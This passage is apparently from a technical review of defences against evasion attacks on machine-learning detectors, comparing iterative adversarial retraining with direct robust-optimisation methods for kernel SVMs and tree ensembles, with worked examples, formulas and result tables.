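If *W* is 10, at most 100 rounds add attacks. But the defender doesn't know *W* in advance, and no such classifier exists if attackers can copy an honest file exactly. The argument also doesn't apply directly to ordinary SVMs, because they tolerate some training errors.

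Defenders can force the loop to stop by ignoring any attack within a small distance *r* of one already in the same list, because a bounded region can hold only finitely many points that are at least *r* apart. If the score changes by at most *G* per unit of distance, ignoring these attacks raises the bound by at most *Gr* for each malicious file.

Cutting-set methods use a tolerance for the same purpose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) confirms that they often get close to the optimum in very few rounds, despite their enormous worst-case limit. When the uncertain values lie in an ellipsoid, there was long no proof that even the basic method finishes in finitely many steps, which may have discouraged people from using it. *On the convergence of cutting-plane methods for robust optimization* (2019) supplies that proof. *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima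 of linear functions* cites an application that needed about four rounds on average, even with 150 time periods, but its own examples often needed more. As with RAD, a small number of rounds is common in robust optimisation, but the theory doesn't predict it.

### Keeping old attacks or replacing them

The line example also showed that two attacks can alternate forever if the defender keeps only the latest one. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that replacing attacks can cause the same endless alternation for linear SVMs. In their model, the attacker can shift every feature of every example, honest or malicious, by up to *ε*. In each round, the attacker starts again from the original data, and the defender trains a new classifier on the attacked data alone. Game theorists call this alternating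 best responses, because each side makes its best reply to the other's last move.

The trouble comes from features whose class averages are so close to zero that the attacker can shift them past it. In one experiment, each of 2,000 features averaged 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and the attacker could shift each feature by 0.02. If the malicious class has the positive averages, each of these features goes through the following cycle.

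| Round | Weight before the attack | Malicious average after the attack | Honest average after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.01 | 0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | 0.03 | −0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.01 | 0.01 | Negative |

The attack changes the feature so that it indicates the wrong class, and the new classifier reverses the sign of the feature's weight. The next attack starts from the original data and pushes the feature in the other direction. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on such a feature never keeps the same sign for two rounds in a row. They also prove that the weights never converge if there are enough of these features, the penalty on the weights is strong enough, and the data meet certain conditions.

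They compared this procedure with a direct robust method that uses the formula for the worst attack. The data had one additional feature that matched the label 70% of the time and that the attacker couldn't reverse. The alternating procedure's classifier was 100% accurate without attacks and 0% accurate under attack. The direct method's classifier was 70% accurate in both cases. It ignored the 2,000 weak features almost entirely, as the theory predicts, and relied on the additional feature.

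On handwritten zeros and ones, the direct method reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth round, compared with about 20% for the alternating procedure. The gap depended on how thoroughly each round retrained the classifier. With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the alternating procedure's accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. When the classifier changes only slightly in response to each set of attacks, its weights probably reflect attacks from several rounds.

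Keeping old attacks has a similar averaging effect. In the example above, the original malicious files average 0.01 on each weak feature and the first attacks average −0.01. Across both sets, each feature averages about zero, so a classifier trained on them gains little from giving it a weight of either sign. Balcan and colleagues find that the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker also shifts the weak features to an average of zero, instead of as far as possible. Their negative result on alternating responses doesn't apply to RAD, because RAD keeps all earlier attacks. But they don't analyse a loop that stores attacks, so their work doesn't show that RAD converges in their setting either.

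### The cost of training

Each round trains the classifier once and runs the oracle once for every malicious example. The last round finds nothing new but takes as much work as any other round with the same amount of data. In Li and colleagues' tests, loops that met the stopping condition did so within 5 to 20 rounds. RAD's speed advantage over SMA with 30 features is a poor guide to what a large kernel SVM requires.

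Retraining is demanding for kernel SVMs because their memory use and training time grow quickly with the number of training examples, and the loop keeps adding more. Suppose a defender starts with 10,000 examples, of which 4,000 are malicious, and every malicious example produces a new attack in each round. The next table assumes that the computer uses 8 bytes to store the similarity between each pair of examples, and that training time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

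| Rounds that add attacks | Training examples | Stored kernel matrix | Work in the latest training run | Work in all runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 7.2 GB | 27 | 65 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 20 GB | 125 | 455 |
| 20 | 90,000 | 65 GB | 729 | 4,473 |

If the first training run takes one minute, the run after ten rounds of new attacks takes about two hours, and all 11 runs together take more than seven and a half. These figures assume cubic growth, which is pessimistic, and SVM solvers often do better. With quadratic growth, the 11 runs would take a little under two hours. The data also grow more slowly if some files stop producing new attacks early. Solvers can avoid storing the whole matrix by recomputing similarities as needed, but this takes more time.

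Retraining also slows the finished detector. To score a new file, a kernel SVM compares it with every training example that has a positive weight. If a fifth of the examples have positive weights, the number of comparisons per file rises from 2,000 to 10,000 after ten rounds. The increase is probably larger in practice, because successful attacks tend to lie near the boundary, where examples are most likely to get a positive weight. Linear classifiers don't slow down, because they have one weight per feature however much data the defender trains them on.

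### The cost of attacking

In the same example, the defender runs the oracle 44,000 times, once for each of the 4,000 malicious files in each of the 11 rounds. With 2,000 binary features, coordinate greedy computes about 2,000 scores to try each feature once. If the SVM compares each input with 5,000 examples, one attack takes 10 million comparisons and all of them take 440 billion. Restarts and repeated passes over the features multiply this figure. The program can save a lot of computation by updating each comparison after a feature changes instead of recomputing it from scratch.

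When attacks modify real files, most of the computing time goes into generating them rather than training. Tong and colleagues added at most 40 attacks per round to about 10,000 training files, so ten rounds enlarged the data by no more than 4%. But each EvadeML search could take up to 960 sandbox tests, so one round could take 38,400 tests and ten rounds 384,000.

Tong and colleagues ran the searches on two servers with 18 processor cores each. If each test took one minute and each core ran one test at a time, 384,000 tests would take about a week, and attacking all 5,586 malicious files would take 2.8 years. These are upper limits, because EvadeML ends a search as soon as it finds a working evasion. Searches therefore get longer as the classifier improves, and in the last round they all fail and run to their full length.

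### Ways to reduce the cost

Li and colleagues propose grouping similar malicious files and attacking only the centre of each group, which reduces both the training work and the number of oracle runs. If the defender in the example sorts the 4,000 malicious files into 100 groups, ten rounds add 1,000 attacks instead of 40,000. The 11 training runs then need about 13 times the original work instead of 455 times, and the oracle runs 1,100 times instead of 44,000. Li and Vorobeychik add that grouping reduces the number of rounds.

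The bound then covers attacks that start from the centres, not from the 4,000 files. For attacks on real files, the defender would have to attack a real file near the centre of each group, because a program can't average PDF files as it can feature vectors.

A warm start keeps all the files and shortens each training run. The solver begins with the weights from the previous round and gives each new attack a weight of zero. This starting point satisfies all the constraints of the SVM training problem, and because the problem is convex, the solver reaches the same minimum loss as training from scratch. A warm start saves less time when the new attacks move the boundary further, so the saving is likely to be smallest in the early rounds, when most attacks succeed.

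Incremental SVM algorithms add one example at a time and adjust the existing weights until the solution is optimal for the enlarged data. This avoids solving the whole problem again, and because the solution is exact, RAD's bound still holds. These algorithms work best when each round adds only a few attacks, as in the PDF experiments. With 4,000 added per round, adjusting for each one may take longer than retraining from scratch. Neither warm starts nor incremental training reduces the number of attacks, so they would have saved Tong and colleagues very little time.

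## Whether kernel SVMs now have a workable direct method

Tong and colleagues wrote in 2017 that retraining was the only defence they could apply to all four of their RBF detectors. But retraining a kernel SVM takes a lot of computation, and its guarantee covers only the training files. A formula for the worst attack, like the one for linear classifiers, would remove the need for an attack program and also apply to new files. Nobody has such a formula for the RBF kernel. Researchers have published three direct methods, but each solves an easier problem instead.

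### Two obstacles

The first obstacle is finding the worst attack. An RBF SVM's score is a sum of peaks and dips, and no formula gives its lowest point within the attacker's budget. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, point out that the training problem is still convex in the classifier, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The difficulty is entirely in the inner maximisation (finding the worst attack), which they call generally intractable.

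The second obstacle is writing down the solution. In a kernel machine, *w* lies in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and no computer can store an arbitrary point in it. Ordinary training avoids this problem because its loss depends on the score only at the training examples. Any part of *w* that doesn't affect those scores makes *w* longer without reducing the loss, so the best *w* has no such part. The best *w* is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' images, which gives the familiar formula with one weight *α* per example. This result is called the representer theorem.

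The robust loss depends on the score at every input the attacker can reach, and with continuous features there are infinitely many. A part of *w* that doesn't affect the scores of the training examples may still raise the score between them, so training can't discard it. Yadav and colleagues note that *w* is then no longer guaranteed to be a finite sum. The best classifier puts its weight on the most damaging versions of the malicious files, and the defender doesn't know before training which versions those are.

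Retraining avoids the second obstacle because each round trains an ordinary SVM on a finite list of files and stored attacks, so the solution is a finite sum over that list. Cutting-set methods avoid it in the same way. With binary features, the attacker can reach only finitely many inputs, so the guarantee still holds in principle, but the sum may be very large. For Hidost and an attacker who flips two features, it could have 461,280 terms for every malicious file.

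### Replacing the attack with a ball in kernel space

Both obstacles disappear if the defender moves the attack into kernel space, where the classifier is linear. An attacker who adds *d* to a file *x* moves its image from *φ(x)* to *φ(x + d)*. For the RBF kernel, the squared distance between the two is

$$\|\varphi(x+d)-\varphi(x)\|^2=k(x+d,x+d)+k(x,x)-2k(x+d,x)=2-2e^{-\gamma\|d\|^2}.$$

If the attacker's change has a straight-line length of at most *B*, the new image therefore lies in a ball around the old one with radius

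$$r=\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma B^2}}.$$

With *γ* = 1 and *B* = 0.3, the radius is about 0.41. By the same reasoning as for linear classifiers, a movement of length *r* lowers the score by at most *r*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector in kernel space. This gives the bound

$$\max_{\|d\|\le B}\ell(f(x+d),+1)\;\le\;\max\big(0,\;1-f(x)+r\|w\|\big).$$

The right-hand side is convex and depends only on *f(x)* and ‖*w*‖. The representer theorem applies again, and the defender can compute ‖*w*‖ from the weights *α* and the similarities between training examples.

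Xu and colleagues derived this relation between the two spaces and stated it as an equality for RBF kernels, but only the inequality holds. For example, if *w* is *φ(x)* and *b* is 0, the score equals *k*(*x*, ·), which is never more than 1. But the ball around *φ(x)* contains a point where the score would be 1 + *r*.

The bound also gives the defender a certificate that any file with a score above *r*‖*w*‖ is safe from every change within the budget. The certificate applies to new files and to any RBF SVM, including a retrained one. It also applies to binary features, because ‖*d*‖² is the number of features the attacker flips. With *γ* = 0.01 and ten flips, the radius *r* is 0.44. The claim that robust optimisation needs continuous features is therefore wrong for RBF SVMs as well as linear classifiers.

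An ordinary RBF SVM already penalises ‖*w*‖, but as with linear SVMs, this is equivalent only to training against an adversary who splits one budget across all the training examples. Even that equivalence can fail for the RBF kernel. It assumes that no classifier in kernel space separates the data, and an RBF kernel can separate any set of distinct inputs. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the loss such an adversary could cause.

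### How cautious the ball is

The ball contains far more points than the attacker can reach. If a file has a single feature, its possible edits trace a curve in kernel space, but the ball extends around that curve in infinitely many dimensions. The lowest score in the ball is at *φ(x)* − *rw*/‖*w*‖, and generally no input maps to that point.

The earlier one-feature example with *γ* = 1 shows the effect. ‖*w*‖ is about 1.41, and the malicious file at 0.5 scores 0.88. The bound certifies this file against changes of up to 0.46, but the attacker has to change it by 1.16 to evade the classifier.

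The gap can be much larger with more files. Suppose there are 50 malicious and 50 benign training files, so different from each other that their similarities are practically zero. Again let *γ* = 1 and *B* = 0.3. A classifier that gives every file a weight of 1, with *b* = 0, scores each malicious file at 1. The attacker can lower that score only to about 0.91, so every attack on the training files fails.

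With the ball, however, the bound allows for a fall of 4.1 because ‖*w*‖ is 10, so it certifies none of the files. Changing the weights doesn't help, because separating the two classes reduces the average loss by at most 0.1‖*w*‖ per file, while protecting the malicious half against the ball adds about 0.21‖*w*‖. The best solution to the kernel-space problem is therefore to set every weight to zero, which means ignoring the features.

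This example is extreme, because real spam and malware come in families whose members resemble each other. A wider kernel also helps. With *γ* = 0.1, the same change moves an image by only 0.13, and the images of files in the same class are closer together. But a wider kernel can't follow as intricate a boundary, so the defender loses some of the flexibility that was the reason for using an RBF kernel.

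### Training a kernel SVM against the ball

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, put the bound into SVM training. They let the attacker change both classes and solve

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac12\|w\|^2+\frac{C}{n}\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)+r\|w\|\big),$$

where *n* is here the number of training examples and *C* sets the weight of the losses. They call this equivalent to adversarial training of a kernel SVM. It is equivalent to the problem with the ball, which is itself only an upper bound on the problem with real inputs.

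They also say that no one had studied how to make kernel SVMs robust, although Tong and colleagues had retrained four of them in 2017. But their own method is very different from retraining, since it runs no attacks during training.

A general-purpose solver could handle this problem for a few thousand files, but the matrix of similarities becomes too large for big datasets. Wu and colleagues avoid it by approximating the kernel with random waves, which are cosines with random frequencies and phases. In its basic form, their algorithm repeats the following steps:

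1. Pick a random training example and a random wave.
2. Compute the example's current score from the waves chosen so far.
3. If the example has a positive loss, add the new wave to the classifier, with a coefficient that pushes the example's score towards its label.
4. Multiply all the earlier coefficients by 1 − *η*(1 + *Cr*/‖*w*‖), where *η* is the step size.

Ordinary training with this algorithm multiplies the coefficients by 1 − *η* instead. The protection adds only this extra shrinkage, so each step takes about as long as in ordinary training. The algorithm doesn't have to store the waves, because it can regenerate each one from the seed of its random number generator.

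Wu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the score falls in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps. The proof assumes that ‖*w*‖ never drops below *Cr* during training. This assumption may fail when the defender wants a lot of protection, and in the example with 100 dissimilar files the optimal ‖*w*‖ is zero.

The experiments compare the method with an undefended kernel SVM and a robust linear SVM. The results below are for the two kernel SVMs, on photographs of cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 and on a large set of handwritten zeros and fours. The gradient attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

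| Attack | Cars and trucks, undefended | Cars and trucks, robust | Digits, undefended | Digits, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 75.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| One gradient step | 65.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Ten gradient steps | 63.3% | 66.4% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| C&W, which looks for the smallest successful change | 47.3% | 51.8% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| ZOO, which sees only the classifier's outputs | 52.8% | 54.9% | 91.9% | 95.3% |

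The protection barely reduced ordinary accuracy, and training time rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 minutes on the photographs and from 50 to 57 minutes on the digits. On the photographs, it helped mostly against the weakest attack, with a gain of 9.6 percentage points against one gradient step but 3.1 against ten. Under C&W, the robust SVM got 51.8% right, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally large classes.

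The robust linear SVM took more than 11 hours on the photographs and 41 hours on the digits. These times are weak evidence about the speed of robust linear training in general, because Wu and colleagues solved the linear problem with a general-purpose package and the kernel problem with a purpose-built, single-pass algorithm.

Kernel width matters a great deal for images. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a straight-line length of 1.74. With *γ* = 1, a ball that covers this change has a radius of 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.41 for a change of any size, so hardly any classifier could withstand it. With *γ* = 0.01, the radius is 0.24.

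The ball may work better than it did in the experiments, because they used only 1,024 random waves. Yadav and colleagues found that Gaussian random-wave classifiers are less robust with few waves. Approximating the kernel with random waves also weakens the certificate, which holds for the exact kernel.

### An exact solution for regression

Ribeiro and colleagues use the same ball for regression, where the target *y* is a number instead of a label and the loss is the squared error. The worst case over the ball again has an exact formula:

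$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}\big(y-\langle w,\varphi(x)+v\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+r\|w\|\big)^2.$$

If the prediction is off by 0.5 and *r*‖*w*‖ is 0.2, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.49. The formula is exact for the ball, so it is as conservative a bound on attacks against real inputs as the SVM version.

The square of a sum is awkward to minimise, but Ribeiro and colleagues rewrite it as a weighted sum of two squares. Training then becomes a series of ordinary kernel ridge regressions. After each one, the algorithm recomputes the penalty on ‖*w*‖ and the weight of every example,

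$$1+\frac{r\|w\|}{|y_i-f(x_i)|}.$$

In this case, an example with an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.4, and one with an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 3. A small constant keeps the weights finite when an error is close to zero. The algorithm usually converges within a few rounds, but each round takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples unless the defender accepts an approximate solution.

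The method doesn't need a differentiable kernel, so it also works with the Laplacian kernel. For small input changes, however, the ball is much larger under the Laplacian kernel than under the RBF kernel. With *γ* = 1, changing one feature by 0.01 moves the input's image in feature space by 0.014 under the RBF kernel and by 0.14 under the Laplacian.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a table for converting a radius into an attack budget, but its formulas for the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels use the radius where the distance formula requires its square. With *γ* = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the table's formula for the Gaussian kernel gives an attack budget of 0.23, but the ball covers changes only up to 0.07.

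The experiments include the closest thing to a direct comparison between a kernel-space method and training on attacks. On the Abalone dataset, which is used to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements, Ribeiro and colleagues compared their method with a kernel model trained on newly generated input attacks for 300 passes through the data. The scores below are *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

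| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.1 in straight-line distance | Attack of 0.1 in each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input attacks limited in straight-line distance | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input attacks limited in each feature | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Ball of radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Ball of radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

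The small ball did far better under attack than adversarial retraining, and its score on unattacked data barely fell. The large ball gave the best protection against the strongest attack, but its score on unattacked data fell by a third.

Training on input attacks barely improved on no defence, which suggests that something was wrong with that baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their own problem is easier to optimise than the baseline's. The size of the training attacks, which the paper gives as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table, may also have been a factor. The baseline didn't store old attacks, so it is not the iterative retraining loop.

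Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to future work. A defender could use regression to fit the labels +1 and −1, but squared error also penalises malicious files that score well above 1, even though their hinge loss is zero.

### Penalising the slope instead

Yadav and colleagues consider the ball often "over-conservative" and return to the measured features. Their method, MARK, assumes that the attacker's changes are small enough for the score to follow a straight slope. For a change of at most *ε* in each feature, the largest fall in the score is then *ε* times the sum of the absolute slopes, ‖∇*f(x)*‖₁. With the logistic loss, training solves

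$$\min_f\;\sum_i\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2,$$

where ‖*f*‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector in kernel space. This problem is convex.

It also has a finite solution, because the objective depends only on the scores and slopes at the training examples. The solution needs the gradient of the kernel as well as the kernel itself. For the RBF kernel, it has the form

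$$f(x)=\sum_i\big(a_i+2\gamma\,\beta_i\cdot(x-x_i)\big)\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}.$$

An ordinary kernel machine places a symmetrical peak or dip at each training example. This method adds a vector *β<sub>i</sub>* that can tilt the peak or dip, which lets training flatten the surface around the example. Each *β<sub>i</sub>* has one entry per feature, so a detector trained on 10,000 files with 2,000 features has 20 million extra coefficients.

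The training algorithm is primal-dual, which means that it updates the classifier and a simulated attack together. It stores one attack vector per training example and repeats these steps on small random batches:

1. Adjust the weights *a<sub>i</sub>* according to the current prediction errors.
2. Move each *β<sub>i</sub>* against the example's stored attack vector.
3. Change the attack vector in the direction of the current slope, and cut off any entry larger than *ε*.

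This alternation resembles retraining, but the algorithm never scores a modified input. The attack vectors matter only through the slope at the original examples.

To make the problem convex, Yadav and colleagues replace the slope of the loss with its maximum value of 1. This is too pessimistic for files that the classifier already handles well. At a score of 3, the slope of the logistic loss is only 0.047, so the method's penalty is about 21 times what the straight-line approximation gives.

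MARK made the kernel machines more robust in the experiments. The test was a search for the smallest change that would fool each model, run on 388 FashionMNIST images that all the models classified correctly. The kernel machine trained with MARK at 8/255 was the most robust, ahead of neural networks trained on attacks of the same size. But of the 13 models compared on this dataset, it had the lowest accuracy without attacks, and the same kind of kernel machine without MARK had the second lowest.

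The search used gradient attacks, and MARK flattens the slopes that such attacks follow. A stronger test would also use attacks that don't depend on the local slope.

### What the slope misses

Yadav and colleagues' objective is an upper bound on a linear approximation to the robust loss. They describe it as an upper bound on the robust loss itself, but the true loss can be higher because the score is non-linear. The next table uses the one-feature example to show how much this can matter when the attacker can move a malicious file by up to 0.3.

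| Position of the file | True fall in the score | Fall predicted by the slope | Slope plus curvature term | Fall allowed by the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The slope predicts the fall in score well at 0.5 but misses almost all of it at 0, where the file is at its own peak. The worst attack there raises the logistic loss from 0.287 to 0.310, which exceeds the supposed upper bound of 0.288. The error is larger for large changes. If the attacker could move 2.5 from the same point, the slope would predict a fall of 0.002, but the true score would drop from 1.10 to −0.68 and the file would evade detection.

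The fourth column shows one way to restore a true bound. For an RBF kernel, if a change has Euclidean length at most *B*, the score can't fall below its linear approximation by more than √3*γB*²‖*w*‖. Adding this term to the penalty would keep the problem convex. The result is less cautious than the ball when *B* is small, because the added term shrinks with *B*², but the ball gives the better bound when *B* is large.

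The reliance on slopes also limits where MARK can be used:

- The loss must be twice differentiable, which rules out the hinge loss. MARK therefore trains kernel logistic regression and not an SVM.
- The kernel must be twice differentiable too. This excludes the Laplacian kernel, although it did well in the comparison of untrained models.
- Changes must be small and limited by a norm. Flipping a binary feature is a jump of 1, and the slope at the starting point may reveal nothing about the score at the other end.
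- A realisable attack has no such limit, and MARK can't tell which combinations of changes leave a PDF file working.

### Direct methods and the PDF detectors

The ball applies to all four of Tong and colleagues' detectors, and the inequality behind it dates from 2008. The claim that retraining was the only option was therefore too strong even in 2017. MARK could be used on PDFRate-R, the only one of the four with real-valued features, if the defender replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss.

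The ball may not protect these detectors against attacks on real files. EvadeML doesn't limit the number of features it changes. With *γ* = 0.01, an attack that flips 100 features moves the image by 1.12, and few useful classifiers can tolerate a ball of that radius. The ball also treats every feature as equally easy to change and can't exclude combinations that no working PDF file has. Retraining on EvadeML's output has neither problem, although it covers only the attacks that EvadeML finds.

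A defender can also combine iterative retraining with robust optimisation. RAD accepts any training algorithm, so each round could train an SVM against a small ball around every stored attack. This would protect against close variants of each attack as well as the attack itself, and might reduce the number of rounds.

The ball is less useful for certifying a classifier that the defender has hardened by retraining alone. As shown earlier for an SVM that allows no training errors and has no constant term, each round that adds attacks raises ‖*w*‖² by at least 1, which shrinks the certificate even as the classifier resists more attacks. For a training file with a score of 1 and *γ* = 1, the largest change the ball can certify is at most 0.23 after ten such rounds and at most 0.07 after 100.

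The main experiments on the three methods show that workable direct methods exist for kernel machines. They don't include the retraining loop, so they can't show whether any of the three produces a more robust kernel SVM than retraining does. PDFRate-R would be a good test case, because both approaches can use its features and kernel, and EvadeML could then attack both classifiers with real files.

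## Whether direct methods do better for tree ensembles and neural networks

For kernel machines, the closest comparison between a direct method and training on attacks was a regression test with a weak baseline. Tree ensembles and neural networks provide better evidence. For tree ensembles, the best direct method clearly beat training on attacks. Neural networks trained on attacks are usually more accurate than those trained by direct methods, but lack the guarantees that direct methods give.

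### Finding the best attack on a tree ensemble

A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses one of the thresholds in the trees. The attacker therefore only has to choose which thresholds to cross, and the number of combinations is finite, even with continuous features. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn this choice into a mixed-integer linear program:

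1. Each test in the trees, such as "feature 4 is below 0.3", gets a variable that is 1 if the modified file passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Any value below 0.3 is also below 0.5, so the program rules out combinations that contradict this.
2. Each leaf, or end point of a tree, gets a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must agree with the tests on the path that leads to it.
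3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a score that evades detection.
4. The solver minimises the cost of the change, which depends only on the interval in which each feature ends up.

The solution is the minimal evasion. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves that there is no solution, no attack exists. The search can take very long, because even deciding whether any input gets the other label is NP-complete for tree ensembles.

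Kantchelian and colleagues tested their program on classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, had a test error of 0.25%, the same as an RBF SVM. But the tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade, whether changes to the image were measured by the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance or the largest change to any pixel. The RBF SVM seemed the hardest to evade. This comparison is unfair to the trees, because the attacks on them were optimal, while the attacks on the SVM used only gradient descent and local search and may have missed smaller changes.

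### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees with what they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to try to fool the current ensemble. The exact program would have been too slow, so they used a fast search that repeatedly changes the single most useful pixel. They then trained the next tree on the original and altered images. They generated more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds, but never trained on more than 24,000 images at once because they replaced the altered ones each round.

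The hardened ensemble needed deeper trees, with up to six tests in a row instead of four, and its test error was 0.20%. It was more robust than the RBF SVM, measured by the number of pixels an attacker has to change. This measurement is less certain than the one for the original trees because the solver hadn't finished after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore reported the best attack it found in an hour, and a smaller one may exist.

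On the other three measures of change, the hardened ensemble was noticeably easier to evade than the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that this is because boosting never revises a tree after adding it, so the trees from the first few rounds, which were trained on few attacks, remain in the final ensemble as weak points. This doesn't happen in neural networks, where every update can change all the weights.

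RAD, the retraining loop with stored attacks, would avoid this problem because it rebuilds the whole ensemble in every round. Adversarial boosting is therefore a weaker form of retraining, and the comparisons below test it rather than RAD.

### Putting the attacker into the choice of split

Training normally builds a tree one split at a time. At each point it tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates the classes. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of malicious files in the group. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The impurity of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of files on each.

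A robust tree learner scores each split after the attacker has moved files across the threshold. Suppose there are six benign and six malicious files, and the attacker can change any feature of a malicious file by up to 0.1. Split A separates the classes perfectly, but five of the malicious files lie within 0.1 of the threshold. Split B puts one file of each class on the wrong side, but only one of the five malicious files on the correct side lies within 0.1 of the threshold.

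| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Left side before the attack | 6 benign | 5 benign, 1 malicious |
| Right side before the attack | 6 malicious | 1 benign, 5 malicious |
| Impurity before the attack | 0 | 0.28 |
| Left side after the attack | 6 benign, 5 malicious | 5 benign, 2 malicious |
| Right side after the attack | 1 malicious | 1 benign, 4 malicious |
| Impurity after the attack | 0.45 | 0.37 |
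| Files labelled correctly, before and after | 12, then 7 | 10, then 9 |

An ordinary learner picks split A, and a robust one picks split B.

With many files near the threshold, checking every combination of moves would take too long. Chen and colleagues' version for boosted trees checks only four cases: none of these files move, all go left, all go right, or they swap sides. This is fast but can miss the worst case. Suppose a split has three benign files on each side and six malicious files on the right that can all cross the threshold. Moving none or all of the malicious files gives an impurity of 0.33, but moving three gives 0.5.

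Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a formula for the worst case, which they use in an algorithm called GROOT. If only malicious files can move, the number that should end up on the left, out of those within reach, is

$$x'=\frac{L_0\,(R_1+I_1)-L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}.$$

*L*<sub>0</sub> and *R*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of benign files on the left and right, *L*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of malicious files on each side that can't cross, and *I*<sub>1</sub> is the number of malicious files that can. The learner rounds the result to a whole number and keeps it between 0 and *I*<sub>1</sub>. For split A, the formula gives 6, so all five files that can cross go left. For the split that Chen and colleagues' four cases get wrong, it gives 3.

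GROOT lets the defender specify how the attacker can change each feature, for example only upwards or not at all. In tests on 14 datasets, Vos and Verwer let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1 of its range. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, accuracy under attack was 34.0% for an ordinary tree, 84.3% for a tree built with Chen and colleagues' four cases, and 87.4% for GROOT. GROOT was about 100 times faster than TREANT, an earlier robust method with similar accuracy under attack. Vos and Verwer didn't compare GROOT with retraining.

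Choosing one split at a time can still produce a poor tree. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, optimise the whole tree at once. An attacker can cause an error on a file only by moving it to a leaf with the wrong label, so the inner maximisation becomes a check of which leaves the file can reach. This leaves a single minimisation problem, which a standard solver can handle. The solver proved that its trees were the best possible on six datasets, but only for trees of depth two or less. The greedy methods scored nearly as well, so they probably lose little on small trees.

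Vos and Verwer also give a limit on accuracy under attack that applies to any classifier, including a retrained one. If an attacker can turn a benign file and a malicious file into the same input, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. If a set of ten files contains two such pairs with no file in common, no classifier can get more than eight right. The defender can compute the largest number of separate pairs before training to find out whether more rounds of retraining could still help on those files. If the attacker can't alter benign files, a pair counts only when the attacker can make the malicious file identical to the benign one.

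### Exact losses and bounds for boosted trees

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) puts the attacker's effect on the whole ensemble into the training loss. It starts with stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one feature, so the score is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. If the attacker can change every feature by up to a fixed amount, the worst attack combines the worst change to each feature. Suppose a malicious file gets 0.5 from one feature and 0.4 from another, and the attacker can lower these to −0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible score is then 0.1, so no attack succeeds.

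This doesn't work for deeper trees, because they test several features and share them with other trees. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst reachable leaf in each tree separately and add up the results, which gives a lower bound on the score. In a made-up example, a file gets 0.6 from one tree and 0.5 from another. Lowering one feature takes the first value to −0.3, and raising the same feature takes the second to −0.4. The bound is −0.7, but the attacker can't move the feature both ways at once, so the true lowest score is 0.2.

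For the trees trained with it, the bound was close to the exact error. On the 2s and 6s, the bound on the error under attack was 4.1% of test images, and the exact figure was 3.8%. The bound is also much faster to compute. For a larger ensemble that recognises all ten digits, it took 4.6 seconds and the exact calculation took 5.5 days.

### Direct methods against training on attacks

Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with Chen and colleagues' method and with adversarial boosting. Their version of adversarial boosting limited how much each feature could change, as the direct methods do, rather than how many pixels could change. The table gives test errors in per cent, first without an attack and then under the worst attack within the budget. They computed the second figure exactly, so it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack program.

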